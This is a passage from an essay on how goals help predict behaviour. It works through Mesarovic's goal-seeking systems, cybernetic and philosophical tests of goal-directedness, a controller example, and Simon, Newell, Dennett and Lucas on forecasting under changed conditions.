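In this example the goal is dispensable because one line of algebra turns it into a formula. Mesarovic's technical motive, mentioned earlier, applies to systems for which nobody has such a formula, so that only a goal provides a constructive specification, or efficient procedure for prediction. The 1967 paper describes itself as an update of his 1964 chapter, with the same basic problems and viewpoint. The 1972 chapter adds that there is no reason to expect the methods then in use for describing input-output mappings to cover every such mapping. A system they don't cover can still obey causality.

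Suppose a delivery driver always takes the shortest round trip from the depot. The input is a list of addresses and the output is a route. No simple formula turns one into the other, and a table would need an entry for every possible list. But a forecaster who knows that the driver's goal is the shortest round trip can work out the route for a new list.

The procedure isn't necessarily efficient. With nine addresses there are 181,440 possible round trips, if we ignore the direction of travel, and a computer can measure them all in moments. With 19 addresses there are about 61 million billion. There are better methods than trying every route, but the forecaster has to get them from somewhere other than the goal. Mesarovic's argument therefore requires a practical way of finding actions that meet the goal, as well as a statement of the goal. If the driver doesn't search perfectly, the forecaster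 also has to know something about how the driver searches.

### One quarter with the executive committee

Fricks's simulated executive committee shows what a complete goal-seeking description can contain. If each of the nine inputs in his terminal description could take only ten values, a table of every combination would need a billion lines. Even that table would be incomplete, because the committee's target depends on profits from earlier quarters, which have to enter through the state. Fricks also finds it very difficult to devise a simple algorithm, based on the state alone, that gives the right output and covers every feature of the planning cycle.

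In the goal-seeking description, he divides the committee into a processing unit, which calculates and revises plans, and a decision-making unit, which evaluates each plan and sends back an instruction. Forecast profit is the sales forecast minus estimated production costs, administrative expenses and commissions. In an invented example, in thousands of dollars, forecast sales are 1,000, production costs 700, administrative expenses 150 and commissions 50, so forecast profit is 100. The target is the average profit of the last four quarters. If those profits were 110, 130, 125 and 115, the target is 120. The forecast is below the target, so the committee starts on its list of adjustments.

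| Step | Forecast | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 100 | 120 | Adjust |
| Lower the cost estimates of two departments | 108 | 120 | Adjust |
| Raise the sales forecasts of products with falling sales | 114 | 120 | Adjust |
| Cut the prices of the two products with the highest margins | 110 | 120 | Adjust |
| Lower the target | 110 | 115 | Adjust |
| Lower the other departments' cost estimates and the administrative estimate | 117 | 115 | Publish |

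The price cut lowers the forecast because the invented figures assume that the firm sells no more units at the lower prices. Raising the sales forecast, however, adds no production costs to the forecast, because Fricks's formula multiplies the cost of each unit by the number sold in the current quarter. Each adjustment also raises an "index of pressure" by a fixed step, and the committee sends the index out with the plan.

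In Mesarovic's terms, G is the forecast, T is the target and R is "at least as large as". Fricks takes the uncertainty set to be the possible numbers of adjustments needed, which at the start are 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. When the original plan falls short, the committee can rule out 0, and when the next plan falls short it can rule out 1. This is learning in Mesarovic's sense, although the committee learns only about the number of adjustments it will need and nothing about its customers. Fricks includes the fall in the target in the rule that sets the standard. That rule stays the same throughout, so the fall is not self-organisation, although it looks like it.

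The goal alone is not enough to predict the published plan, because many plans reach the target. If the committee had lowered all its cost estimates before raising any sales forecast, the forecast would have gone from 100 to 108, then 115, then 121. The committee would have published after three adjustments, with the original target and no price cut. Predicting which acceptable plan the committee chooses also requires knowing the order of its list. Fricks therefore makes the strategy part of the goal. His version of a goal has four parts, which produce the strategies, the performance values, the standards and the comparisons between them.

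Fricks seems to have simply written a program, a rule from inputs to outputs that would run just as well if nobody called the target a goal. Someone who prefers terminal descriptions could object on these grounds, and Fricks himself says that the committee is "nothing but an information processing unit". But thinking about the goal gives him a way to arrange the program. The comparison between forecast and target explains why the committee goes on adjusting and when it stops, and he expects the same arrangement to describe the firm's sales managers and foremen.

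### The setting and the search

Mesarovic later developed the theory with Yasuhiko Takahara, who worked on the 1978 paper. *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning* (Cody and Beling, 2021) restates Mesarovic and Takahara's definition and applies it to machine learning. The definition divides a goal-seeking system into two parts. The functional part produces the output y from the input x and an internal setting θ. The goal-seeking part uses x and y to choose θ. In the room example, θ is the amount of heating, and the functional part adds it to the outdoor temperature.

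Two relations describe how the system chooses a setting. The goal relation G assigns a value to each combination of setting, input and output, such as the distance between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. The seeking relation E is the set of allowed combinations of setting, input, output and value, for instance only those in which that distance is at most 1 degree.

In a learning system, the functional part is the rule the system has learned, and the goal-seeking part is the algorithm that picks the rule from data. Suppose the rule is y = θx and the data are two observations, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 3). The usual goal is to minimise the average squared error. If θ is 1, both predictions are too low by 1 and the average is 1. If θ is 2, the average is 0.5. The best setting is 1.6, with an average of 0.1, and the system will then predict 4.8 for x = 3. Cody and Beling prove that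 this kind of learning, empirical risk minimisation, is a special case of their definition. The goal and the data explain why θ is 1.6, but the learned rule y = 1.6x is an ordinary terminal description, which includes neither.

Cody and Beling also say that, in general, G and E can't be composed to obtain the learning algorithm. Composing them would mean feeding the output of one into the other, but G needs a setting before it can give a value, and E is supposed to supply that setting. A single value isn't enough for E either, because knowing only that θ = 2 gives an average error of 0.5 doesn't show whether another setting would do better. G and E therefore give a condition that the chosen setting has to meet, not two steps that produce it.

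*Mesarovician Abstract Learning Systems* (Cody, 2021) makes the stronger claim that no one can specify a goal-seeking system as a composition of input-output systems. This goes too far if it means that a system built from input-output parts can't seek a goal. For the line above, a formula gives the setting directly from the data. It multiplies each x by its y, adds the results to get 8, and divides by the sum of the squared x values, which is 5. Where no formula exists, a computer can try one setting after another and store the best so far. Every step of that search is an input-output operation, and the stored setting is a state.

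Cody accepts that one can describe the same learner at several levels. At the simplest level, it is a single mapping from data and a new input to an output. One level down, it is an algorithm that feeds a setting into a rule, with the algorithm treated as a black box. Only the most detailed description includes G and E, and it is less simple than the others. From this, Cody warns engineers that a learning system may fail even though each of its parts works. The same can happen in much simpler loops. The heat pump that read its thermometer once a minute followed its equation exactly, and so did the room, but together they drove the temperature further from the target with every reading.

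## The goal as what stays constant, tested on hard cases

Under Mesarovic's definitions, a marble that always comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl is an open-loop goal-seeking system if we say its goal is to be at the bottom. Many philosophers and biologists wanted a stricter test that would count a woodpecker hunting for grubs as goal-seeking but not the marble.

Most accounts of goal-directed behaviour began with what stays constant. Someone who wants a drink will take the glass from the table or the shelf, with either hand, and will reach around a lamp if it is in the way. The movements have little in common except how they end. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) explains the two properties that the philosopher Ernest Nagel saw in such behaviour. Plasticity means that a system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different paths. Persistence means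 that it keeps heading for that end after something has pushed it off course.

Six cases make good tests: a marble settling in a bowl, a pendulum swinging to rest, a river reaching the sea, a thermostat, a homing missile, and a person searching for the Holy Grail, which we'll assume does not exist. The marble rolls to the bottom from any side of the bowl and returns if somebody flicks it. If a landslide blocks the river, the water rises until it flows over or around the debris. Yet most people would say that only the thermostat, the missile, and the person involve goals.

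### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to identify purpose using only a terminal description, meaning an object's inputs and outputs. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

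They first set aside passive behaviour, in which the object is not the source of the energy it puts out. This excludes the marble, which rolls back with energy from the flick, and by similar reasoning the pendulum and the river. They call active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They add that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, so signals from the goal must direct it at some point. A target-seeking torpedo meets these conditions, as a homing missile or a thermostat would, but a roulette wheel, a clock and a gun do not.

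The energy test excludes too much. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives the soaring flight of a bird as an example of passive behaviour, because the air supplies the energy. A vulture that soars towards a carcass and corrects for every gust would fail the test, although it is no less directed than the torpedo.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also treats some similar cases differently. It counts a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, even though the strike is too fast to correct on the way. It also counts a machine set to hit a lamp, even though the machine can't detect light. It excludes a gun, but it is hard to see how that machine differs from a gun aimed at the lamp.

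Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a motionless rock in a stream is behaving, because the water moves past it. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", and that in the ordinary sense even the hands of a clock are correlated with each other. This is a serious problem for the 1943 definition, because a good clock keeps in step with the turning of the earth. That sounds like a definite correlation in time, so the definition seems to count the clock as purposeful after all.

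Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything they had written. They could have answered him better with their own requirement of feedback. An ordinary clock set five minutes slow stays slow, whereas a radio-controlled clock compares its time with a broadcast signal and corrects itself. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The torpedo's makers did choose its target, but an observer who knew nothing about them could still move the ship and see whether the torpedo turned.

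### Many routes to one end

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed to identify goal-directedness by plasticity, which Lee and McShea describe in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020) as movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. His test doesn't involve energy or feedback. It counts the missile, the thermostat and the vulture as goal-directed, but also the marble, the pendulum and the river, a problem critics call overbreadth.

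The river passes Braithwaite's test, but describing it by a goal gives worse predictions than a simple physical rule, which is why the test's overbreadth matters. If the goal is to reach the sea, the prediction is wrong for the Jordan, which ends in the Dead Sea, a lake far below sea level. If the goal is to get as low as possible, the prediction is wrong for water in a mountain hollow, which won't climb a one-metre ridge to reach the valley beyond, as a walker heading for the valley would. The rule that water runs down the slope it is on predicts both cases correctly.

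In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff described how a system's responses match its circumstances, a relation he called directive correlation. Suppose a missile is following a ship and the ship turns north. The turn means the ship will later be further north, and it makes the missile steer north too. If the ship had turned south, it would have ended up further south and the missile would have steered south. The missile hits the ship if both go the same way and misses if they don't. A response is directively correlated with the surroundings when an earlier event produces both, in the matching pairs that bring about the goal. Similarly, an open window in a heated room increases both the loss of heat and the running time of the heater. This account doesn't require a future event to cause a present one.

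Unfortunately, the marble seems to fit. The flick puts it on the left side of the bowl and also produces the rightward force needed to return it to the bottom.

### Independent variables

Sommerhoff therefore required the variables to be independent, and Nagel adopted this requirement. Two variables are independent if any value of one could occur with any value of the other. An ideal pendulum fails this requirement because the bob's position determines the force returning it along its arc. When the bob on a one-metre string is 10 centimetres to the right of its lowest point, that force must be a tenth of the bob's weight.

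A steam engine with a Watt governor passes this test. The governor has weighted arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If an engineer unhooks the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The laws of nature alone don't link the two, so the link must come from how the machine is built. Nagel needed some such condition because he accepted that without one, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the term would be superfluous.

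In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests and rejects six versions of the condition. Requiring two independent variables excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum, but not one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath.

Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes a textbook goal-directed system, the one that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, but each responds only to the water concentration, not to the other. Nagel later required that the system itself bring about the balance, as the governor does. Bedau replies that the bowl does this too, since smashing the bowl would destroy the balance.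 This seems right, because the bowl's shape links force to position much as the governor links steam to speed.

Bedau concludes that the marble isn't goal-directed because its motion has no value. A woodpecker's hunting is good for the woodpecker, but water flowing downhill need not be good for anything. If a creature had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system because it would help the creature stay upright. But Bedau also says the marble would move exactly as it did before. Value may therefore explain why we are willing to speak of a goal, but it can't improve a forecast of the marble's motion. Requiring value also makes moths a hard case, since they seem directed towards a flame that will kill them.

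### Searching for something that does not exist

Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people search for things such as the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail. No signal from the Grail can correct the searcher's course, so the feedback account doesn't count her as goal-directed. Plasticity excludes her too, since no route leads to the Grail. Lee and McShea report that Ehring raised a similar objection to Nagel in 1984. If a system must be able to adjust itself until it reaches its goal, it can't have an impossible goal. Okasha's example is a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

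Ordinary failure is less of a problem. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) observe that lions usually fail to catch gazelles, and argue that a lion certain of success would have no need to try. An observer can still see the lion turn when the gazelle turns and succeed on other days, whereas nobody can see a searcher respond to the Grail.

The usual answer is to look for the goal inside the searcher. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry worked from a definition of purpose as action determined by its agreement with what the agent expects, and an agent can expect something that doesn't exist. The biologist Ernst Mayr placed the goal in an inner program, mainly a genetic one. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but has no goal, and Okasha thinks that, given modern genetics, the genetic program is a metaphor at best.

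Okasha thinks it is more promising to require an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. Someone searching for the Holy Grail then counts as goal-directed because she has a mental picture of it. But he doubts that this requirement covers everything biologists have called goal-directed, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog.

One could also appeal to what the searcher would do in other circumstances. She would stop if she found a cup that matched the descriptions, and she would move on to the next chapel if this one turned out to be empty. Okasha grants that this hypothetical behaviour may help but prefers to rely on inner states.

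| Test | Marble | Pendulum | River | Thermostat | Missile | Grail searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own energy, and feedback from the goal | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plasticity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plasticity, persistence and two independent variables | Only if not idealised | Only if not idealised | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaviour that benefits someone | Only if used | Only if used | Only if used | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
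| Inner representation of the goal | No | No | No | If it has a dial | Depends on design | Yes |

Only the last test can match the common verdict on all six cases, and an outside observer can't apply it directly. For forecasting behaviour, counting the marble as having a goal does little harm, because "it will end up at the bottom" is usually correct. Excluding the searcher does more harm, because her goal predicts where she will look next, as long as the forecaster doesn't also predict that she will find the Grail.

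### Attractors, functions and frequent effects

The marble's resting place is an attractor, a state or repeating cycle that a system settles into from many starting points. A system's goal may not be an attractor. For example, the heat pump that overcorrected every minute never settled at its target. A system can also settle somewhere other than its goal. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room with the 1,200-watt heater settles at 17 degrees and returns to 17 after somebody airs it. Bedau uses this point to argue against tests based only on plasticity and persistence, since they assign the wrong goal to a defective system.

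Changing the outside temperature distinguishes the attractor from the goal. The weak heater can keep the room up to 12 degrees warmer than the air outside. At 6 degrees outside the room settles at 18, at 7 degrees at 19, and at 8 degrees at 20. At 9 or 10 degrees outside the room stays near 20, because the thermostat now turns the heater off part of the time. The attractor rises with the outside temperature until it reaches the goal. If somebody tilts the marble's bowl, the resting place moves to the new lowest point, and nothing acts to restore the old one.

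*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* suggests that a goal-directed system should reach the same result in varied circumstances and that its parts should also work together. It is hard to define "working together" in a way that includes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the same blood but not to each other.

A biological function is, on a standard view, an effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. It can differ from the goal of the behaviour. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. To predict what the plankton will do under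 a lamp, we need to know the goal, because the light may no longer have anything to do with predators. Some things, such as a stag's antlers, have a function but no goal.

An effect can happen often without being a goal. A thermostat may click every time it switches the heater on, and it may click more reliably than it keeps the room warm. But if somebody muffles the click, nothing in the system changes to bring the sound back, whereas the heater runs for longer if somebody opens a window. A system can also have a goal that it usually fails to reach. When a lion chases a gazelle, the gazelle usually escapes, even though the lion is trying to catch it.

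### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea put off the search for a definition and measured the two properties in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Suppose that G of a system's N moves bring it closer to the goal, and that random movement would do so in a fraction R of cases. Persistence is then

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

which is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is towards the goal. For plasticity they plot the length of the route against the starting distance and fit a straight line with slope S. Plasticity is 1/S, so a system that always takes the shortest route scores 1.

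They applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where a chemical attractant grew steadily stronger towards one end. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, so 52 of every 100 moves were towards the attractant. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on which of two lines across the channel they chose as the goal. In a second experiment, a person moved a finger over a metal plate 40 times to find a hidden source of heat. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at all but the largest distances. Plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of starting distance added 5.7 steps to the route.

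Lee and McShea conclude from these results that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The results support the first conclusion well, since the person's persistence was clearly higher within about 10 centimetres of the source, where the heat could be felt. The evidence for the second is weaker. The bacteria showed low persistence and high plasticity, and the person showed the opposite pattern, but Lee and McShea say that numbers from such different experiments are not meaningfully comparable. The plasticity figures also include only bacteria that reached the line.

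The measures can't distinguish the marble from the missile, and Lee and McShea don't claim that they can. A marble sliding through thick syrup goes straight to the bottom and scores 1 on both. A swinging pendulum spends about half its time moving away from its lowest point, so its persistence is close to 0, even though it will certainly stop there. Someone who always wandered for 100 steps and then walked straight to the goal would score 1 on plasticity, because the formula depends only on how much each extra unit of distance adds. Both measures require the goal's location, so neither applies to the search for the Grail.

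### Where the observer draws the boundary

All of these tests can be applied only after someone has decided what belongs to the system. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that this decision determines whether there is a goal to find. When many starting states lead to one end state, the end state no longer shows where the system began. But the basic laws of physics are reversible and never destroy that information, so it must have moved outside the system. The marble, for instance, comes to rest because friction turns its energy into heat, and one could still work out where it started from a complete record of every molecule in the bowl and the air.

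Samengo's main example is a gas in two connected chambers. An imaginary creature, Maxwell's demon, opens a small door between them for molecules going from right to left and shuts it against those going the other way. Eventually all the gas is on the left, wherever the molecules started. If the system is the gas alone, it behaves as though its goal were to shrink. If the system also includes the demon and its memory, which holds a record of every molecule it has handled, different starting states lead to different end states and the apparent goal disappears.

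Once an observer has chosen a boundary, whether different starting states lead to the same end is a matter of fact, so goals are not arbitrary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a related argument about artificial agents. Some boundaries are also wrong for particular purposes. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* warns against crediting a part with a goal that belongs only to the whole. A thermostat on a shop counter switches at the same readings as it would at home, but it doesn't keep anything near 20 degrees, because that takes the whole loop of thermostat, heater and room.

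Samengo thinks that people attribute goals because it helps them predict with less effort. This view is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as a rational agent when that helps to predict it. People do this mainly when the real source of the order is hidden or takes too much effort to represent. This may be why hardly anyone attributes a goal to the marble, since gravity and the shape of the bowl are easy to see and reason about. Attributing a goal to the gas works well as long as the demon keeps working. If the demon works only on weekdays, a forecaster who left it out of the system will be wrong every weekend, and will need separate descriptions of the gas for weekdays and weekends.

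## The argument that a goal predicts behaviour in new conditions

We can now set out the claim that a goal predicts better in new conditions as an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The goal stays the same when conditions change.
2. The system adjusts its actions to the new conditions.
3. The forecaster knows what the system can do and what it knows.
4. The forecaster has identified the goal correctly.
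5. Therefore, the forecaster can work out the new behaviour from the goal, but not from the old input-output mapping.

The argument needs two small qualifications. First, the goal has to favour one action over the others. The profit target of Fricks's executive committee did not, because many plans reached it. Second, the old mapping fails only if the change affects something the mapping leaves out. For example, a table of heating hours with separate columns for open and closed windows will still work when a window is open.

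### A controller in changed surroundings

Let x be a quantity that a controller should hold at zero, such as the lean of a balanced pole, and let u be the controller's action. In a simplified model, x changes at the rate

dx/dt = a·x + b·u

Here a is how fast a lean grows by itself, and b is how strongly the action affects it. The controller's goal is to minimise the total over time (the integral) of q·x² + r·u², where q is the penalty on leaning and r is the penalty on effort.

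Suppose the controller follows the rule u = −k·x, where k is its gain. If b·k is larger than a, any lean dies away, and the total penalty from a starting lean of 1 is

(q + r·k²) / (2(b·k − a))

A higher gain removes the lean sooner but takes more effort. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best gain:

k = (a + √(a² + b²·q/r)) / b

An observer watches the controller while a and b are both 1 and finds that u is always −3x, so the terminal description is a gain of 3. To find the goal, the observer solves 3 = 1 + √(1 + q/r), which gives q/r = 3. Only the ratio of the penalties q and r matters, because doubling both would not change what the controller does.

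If a stronger motor raises b to 2, the old mapping still predicts a gain of 3. The goal predicts a gain of (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.30, because each action now has twice the effect and less control input is needed.

But suppose the controller is just an amplifier that multiplies its input by −3. It will keep doing so with the new motor, so the mapping still predicts its output, while the forecast from the goal is wrong. Records from before the change would be identical whether or not anything resets the gain, so they can't be used to test the premise that the system adjusts, however many there are. The forecaster has to test it some other way, for example by learning how the controller works.

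The result also changes when the other premises fail. The table lists several controllers that all had a gain of 3 when b was 1.

| Controller | Gain when b = 2 |
|---|---|
| Has the goal q/r = 3 and knows the new b | 2.30 |
| Fixed amplifier | 3 |
| Has the goal q/r = 3 but thinks b is still 1 | 3 |
| Has the goal q/r = 3 but thinks b is 1.5 | 2.52 |
| Knows the new b, but its goal has changed to q/r = 6 | 3 |
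| Really aims to make any lean shrink at a fixed rate | 1.50 |

### Why a goal might carry over

Simon (1996) gives one version of the argument in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He distinguishes a system's "inner environment", its materials and organisation, from the "outer environment" in which it operates. He says we can often predict a system's behaviour from its goals and outer environment, "with only minimal assumptions about the inner environment". His reason is that systems with very different insides can serve the same goal in the same surroundings, as weight-driven and battery-driven clocks do.

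Simon's example is a firm that faces a new sales tax. If we know only that the firm maximises profit, we can often predict how it will change its prices. Suppose a product costs 20 to make and the number of items the firm sells is 100 minus the price. Profit is highest at a price of 60, or at 65 with a tax of 10 on each item. A firm that always charges three times its costs would also have charged 60 before the tax, but if it treats the tax as a cost, it will now charge 90.

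The second firm would earn 600 instead of the 1,225 it could have earned, which is a strong reason to reconsider its rule. By contrast, the amplifier's penalty with the new motor is only about 4 per cent above the lowest possible. The assumption that a system adjusts is more plausible when failing to adjust causes a large loss, provided that something in or around the system can respond to that loss.

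The computer scientist Allen Newell gave a more abstract version in 1981. He proposed that one can describe a computer or a person at a "knowledge level", above the level of its program. At this level, an agent consists of a body that can act, some knowledge and some goals. The agent follows a single law, the principle of rationality, under which it selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

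Newell deliberately leaves out how the agent processes its knowledge. The forecaster can often see the surroundings that the agent knows about, and Newell thinks goals are "relatively stable characteristics" that one can infer from behaviour. The forecaster can then imagine having the agent's goals and work out what to do, using their own reasoning instead of a theory of how the agent works internally.

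Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes his intentional stance in similar steps. We treat a system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to get what it wants, based on what it believes.

Dennett illustrates the power of this method with a contest between a human and a Martian who can predict the motion of every particle. Both hear Mrs Gardner take a call from someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. Dennett says the human's success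 would look like magic to someone who didn't think in terms of beliefs and desires.

The contest shows that the human needs far less information, but not that describing people by their goals is more accurate, because both contestants are right. A better comparison here is with a neighbour who has only recorded the household's comings and goings. If the caller has always come home alone at six by the same road, the neighbour will predict that this will happen again today. If that road is closed, the neighbour's record doesn't cover the case, but the human can still expect the car to come another way.

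In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and designers express its goal as a numerical reward function. In a 2000 paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, Ng and Russell wrote that the whole field presupposes that the reward function is a more transferable definition of a task than the policy. For example, a delivery robot's policy might include turning left at the stairs. If somebody blocks the corridor on the left, the old policy takes the robot into the barrier, but a designer with the reward function and a new map can compute another route. However, Ng and Russell called this claim a presupposition and had not tested it. The claim is also about what a designer can reuse, and the robot itself will keep turning left unless somebody retrains it.

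*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and contains a network that picks a move for each position. Fully describing this network as a mapping from positions to moves takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" takes a few words. The goal also helps us predict sensible moves in positions that have never occurred. But the trained network is as fixed as the amplifier. If the rules of a match were changed so that the player with less territory won, someone relying on the goal would expect the network to play completely differently, but it would keep picking moves suited to surrounding territory.

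### Economic relations that shift with policy

Economists faced this problem in practice because governments asked them about policies that nobody had tried. Heckman (2010) explains in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that early econometricians called a relation structural if it would stay the same under a class of policy changes. They could then use it to forecast the effects of any policy in that class.

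The economist Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that a forecaster often needs only some combination of the structural quantities, one that the policy doesn't change. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim. In the control example, the ratio q/r is such a combination, so the forecaster doesn't need to know q and r separately. If a and b are unchanged, we can predict how the controller will respond to a harder push from the gain of 3, without mentioning a goal.

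In 1976, Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* used the same idea to criticise the large economic forecasting models of the time. These models consisted of relations such as the one between people's income and their spending. Lucas argued that such relations are decision rules, which people choose to suit the prices, taxes and incomes they expect. A new policy changes what people should expect, so it changes the rules, and a model that keeps the old ones will predict the policy's effects wrongly. Lucas credits Marschak, among others, with anticipating this argument. Todd and Wolpin (2023) still call invariance to policy changes critical to any attempt to evaluate a programme before anyone has tried it.

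Lucas's clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15 per cent of its value in a year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14 per cent. A year's use then costs 29, with 14 in interest and 15 in lost value. If a permanent credit takes 10 per cent off the price, the machine costs 90, its resale value also falls by a tenth, and a year's use costs 26.10. If the credit is for this year only, the firm pays 90 plus 12.60 in interest, and at the end of the year it has a machine worth the full 85, because next year's buyers will get no credit. A year's use then costs 17.60.

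The temporary credit therefore lowers the cost by 11.40 and the permanent one by 2.90, although the firm receives the same 10 this year either way. Lucas also calculates the effect of credits that come and go according to a known rule. If a credit lasts one year and returns after an average of five, switching it on raises the stock of equipment that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts, because that method treats every tax change as permanent. He expects a more realistic model of delays to reduce this figure somewhat, but still thinks the error could be severalfold.

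His example about inflation is better known. Suppose firms produce more only when prices rise faster than the firms expected, and each percentage point of surprise adds half a per cent to output. In a country where inflation averages 2 per cent and firms expect that, output will be 1 per cent above trend in a year when inflation is 4 per cent. Economists who study such years will find what looks like a reliable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4 per cent, firms will come to expect it, the surprise will disappear, and output will return to trend.

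These calculations assume imaginary firms that optimise and understand the policy. They prove that a relation can fit the past perfectly and still give wrong predictions about a new policy. Because they don't show that real firms behave this way, they support the conclusion only as far as real firms meet those premises.

### Goals that change

Economists who followed Lucas looked for something more stable than the old relations, mainly people's preferences and the technology available to firms. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, judged the results mixed at best, writing that economic data "have not yielded many stable structural parameters". Loosely specified models that relied less on economic theory described the data more accurately.

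This finding casts doubt on the first premise. Preferences may well be stable even if the estimates are not, because economists may have written down the wrong preferences, but that would undermine the premise that the forecaster has identified the goal. A better reply is that accurate descriptions of the past do not answer questions about untried policies. Heckman reports that critics of the looser models made this complaint, because those models had moved away from the original aim of evaluating policy.

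The argument requires only that the goal survive the change in question. Someone may want different things at 20 and at 60 but still want to get to work on the day the bridge closes. A forecast based on a goal is more likely to fail when a change affects what is worth having than when it affects only how to get it. For example, a firm in a price war may stop trying to maximise this year's profit and start trying to ruin its rival.

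A forecaster has to state the goal before seeing the new behaviour. Otherwise, the forecaster can explain away a failed forecast by saying that the goal must have changed. If the controller's gain stays at 3 with the new motor, for example, the forecaster can always say that q/r has risen from 3 to 6. Dennett's example of a lectern shows why this kind of explanation predicts nothing. We could say that the lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But we already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

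### Habits and slow adjustment

A person whose office has moved may drive to the old one on the first morning. An input-output description that maps "eight o'clock on a weekday" to the old route predicts this mistake. By the following week the person drives to the new office, as the goal of getting to work predicts. Experimenters can separate habits from goal-directed actions by changing what an action leads to, but everyday behaviour is often a mixture of the two.

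Sometimes the adjustment takes far longer, because natural selection makes it over many generations. Simon notes that we can predict from a snowy landscape that many of the animals will be white, while knowing little about their biology. If one winter brought no snow, those animals would still be white, and easy to see against the bare ground. Similarly, Dennett says that in a place with late spring storms, one should plant apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. This is good advice, but the tree's caution is a fixed response that earlier springs selected, so a long warm spell in midwinter may still make it blossom too soon.

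In these cases, a defender of the argument can say that the mapping predicts how the system will behave at first and the goal predicts how it will behave once it has adjusted. I think that is right for the commuter, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will ever adjust. Suppose the amplifier keeps its old motor, so that b is 1, but the pole becomes harder to balance and a rises to 4. A controller with the original goal would raise its gain to 8.36. The amplifier's gain stays at 3, which is no longer enough to balance the pole, so the pole falls over. The amplifier has no means of changing its gain, even though the penalty for not changing it is now enormous.

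### Limited competence and false beliefs

Newell acknowledged that his principle often fails. It works well for predicting that someone can find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers. It works poorly for predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will conclude from a new set of mathematical axioms in a short time. Those predictions require knowing how the person's memory and reasoning work, which a knowledge-level description leaves out.

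Even complete information about an agent's knowledge and goals may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. One hides a tiger that will kill him, and the other a beautiful woman whom he will marry. The princess knows which is which. She nods towards a door, he opens it, and the story ends without revealing what was behind it. She wants him to live but does not want to lose him to a rival, and the description does not determine which goal she acts on.

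Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete for this reason, and thinks that whole ranges of behaviour can be described only at the level of the program beneath it. In a short note, *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy similarly argues that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories. An approximate theory can still be very useful. Dennett points out that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering. Someone who knows that the player wants to win can ignore the rest, even if they can't predict which move the player will make.

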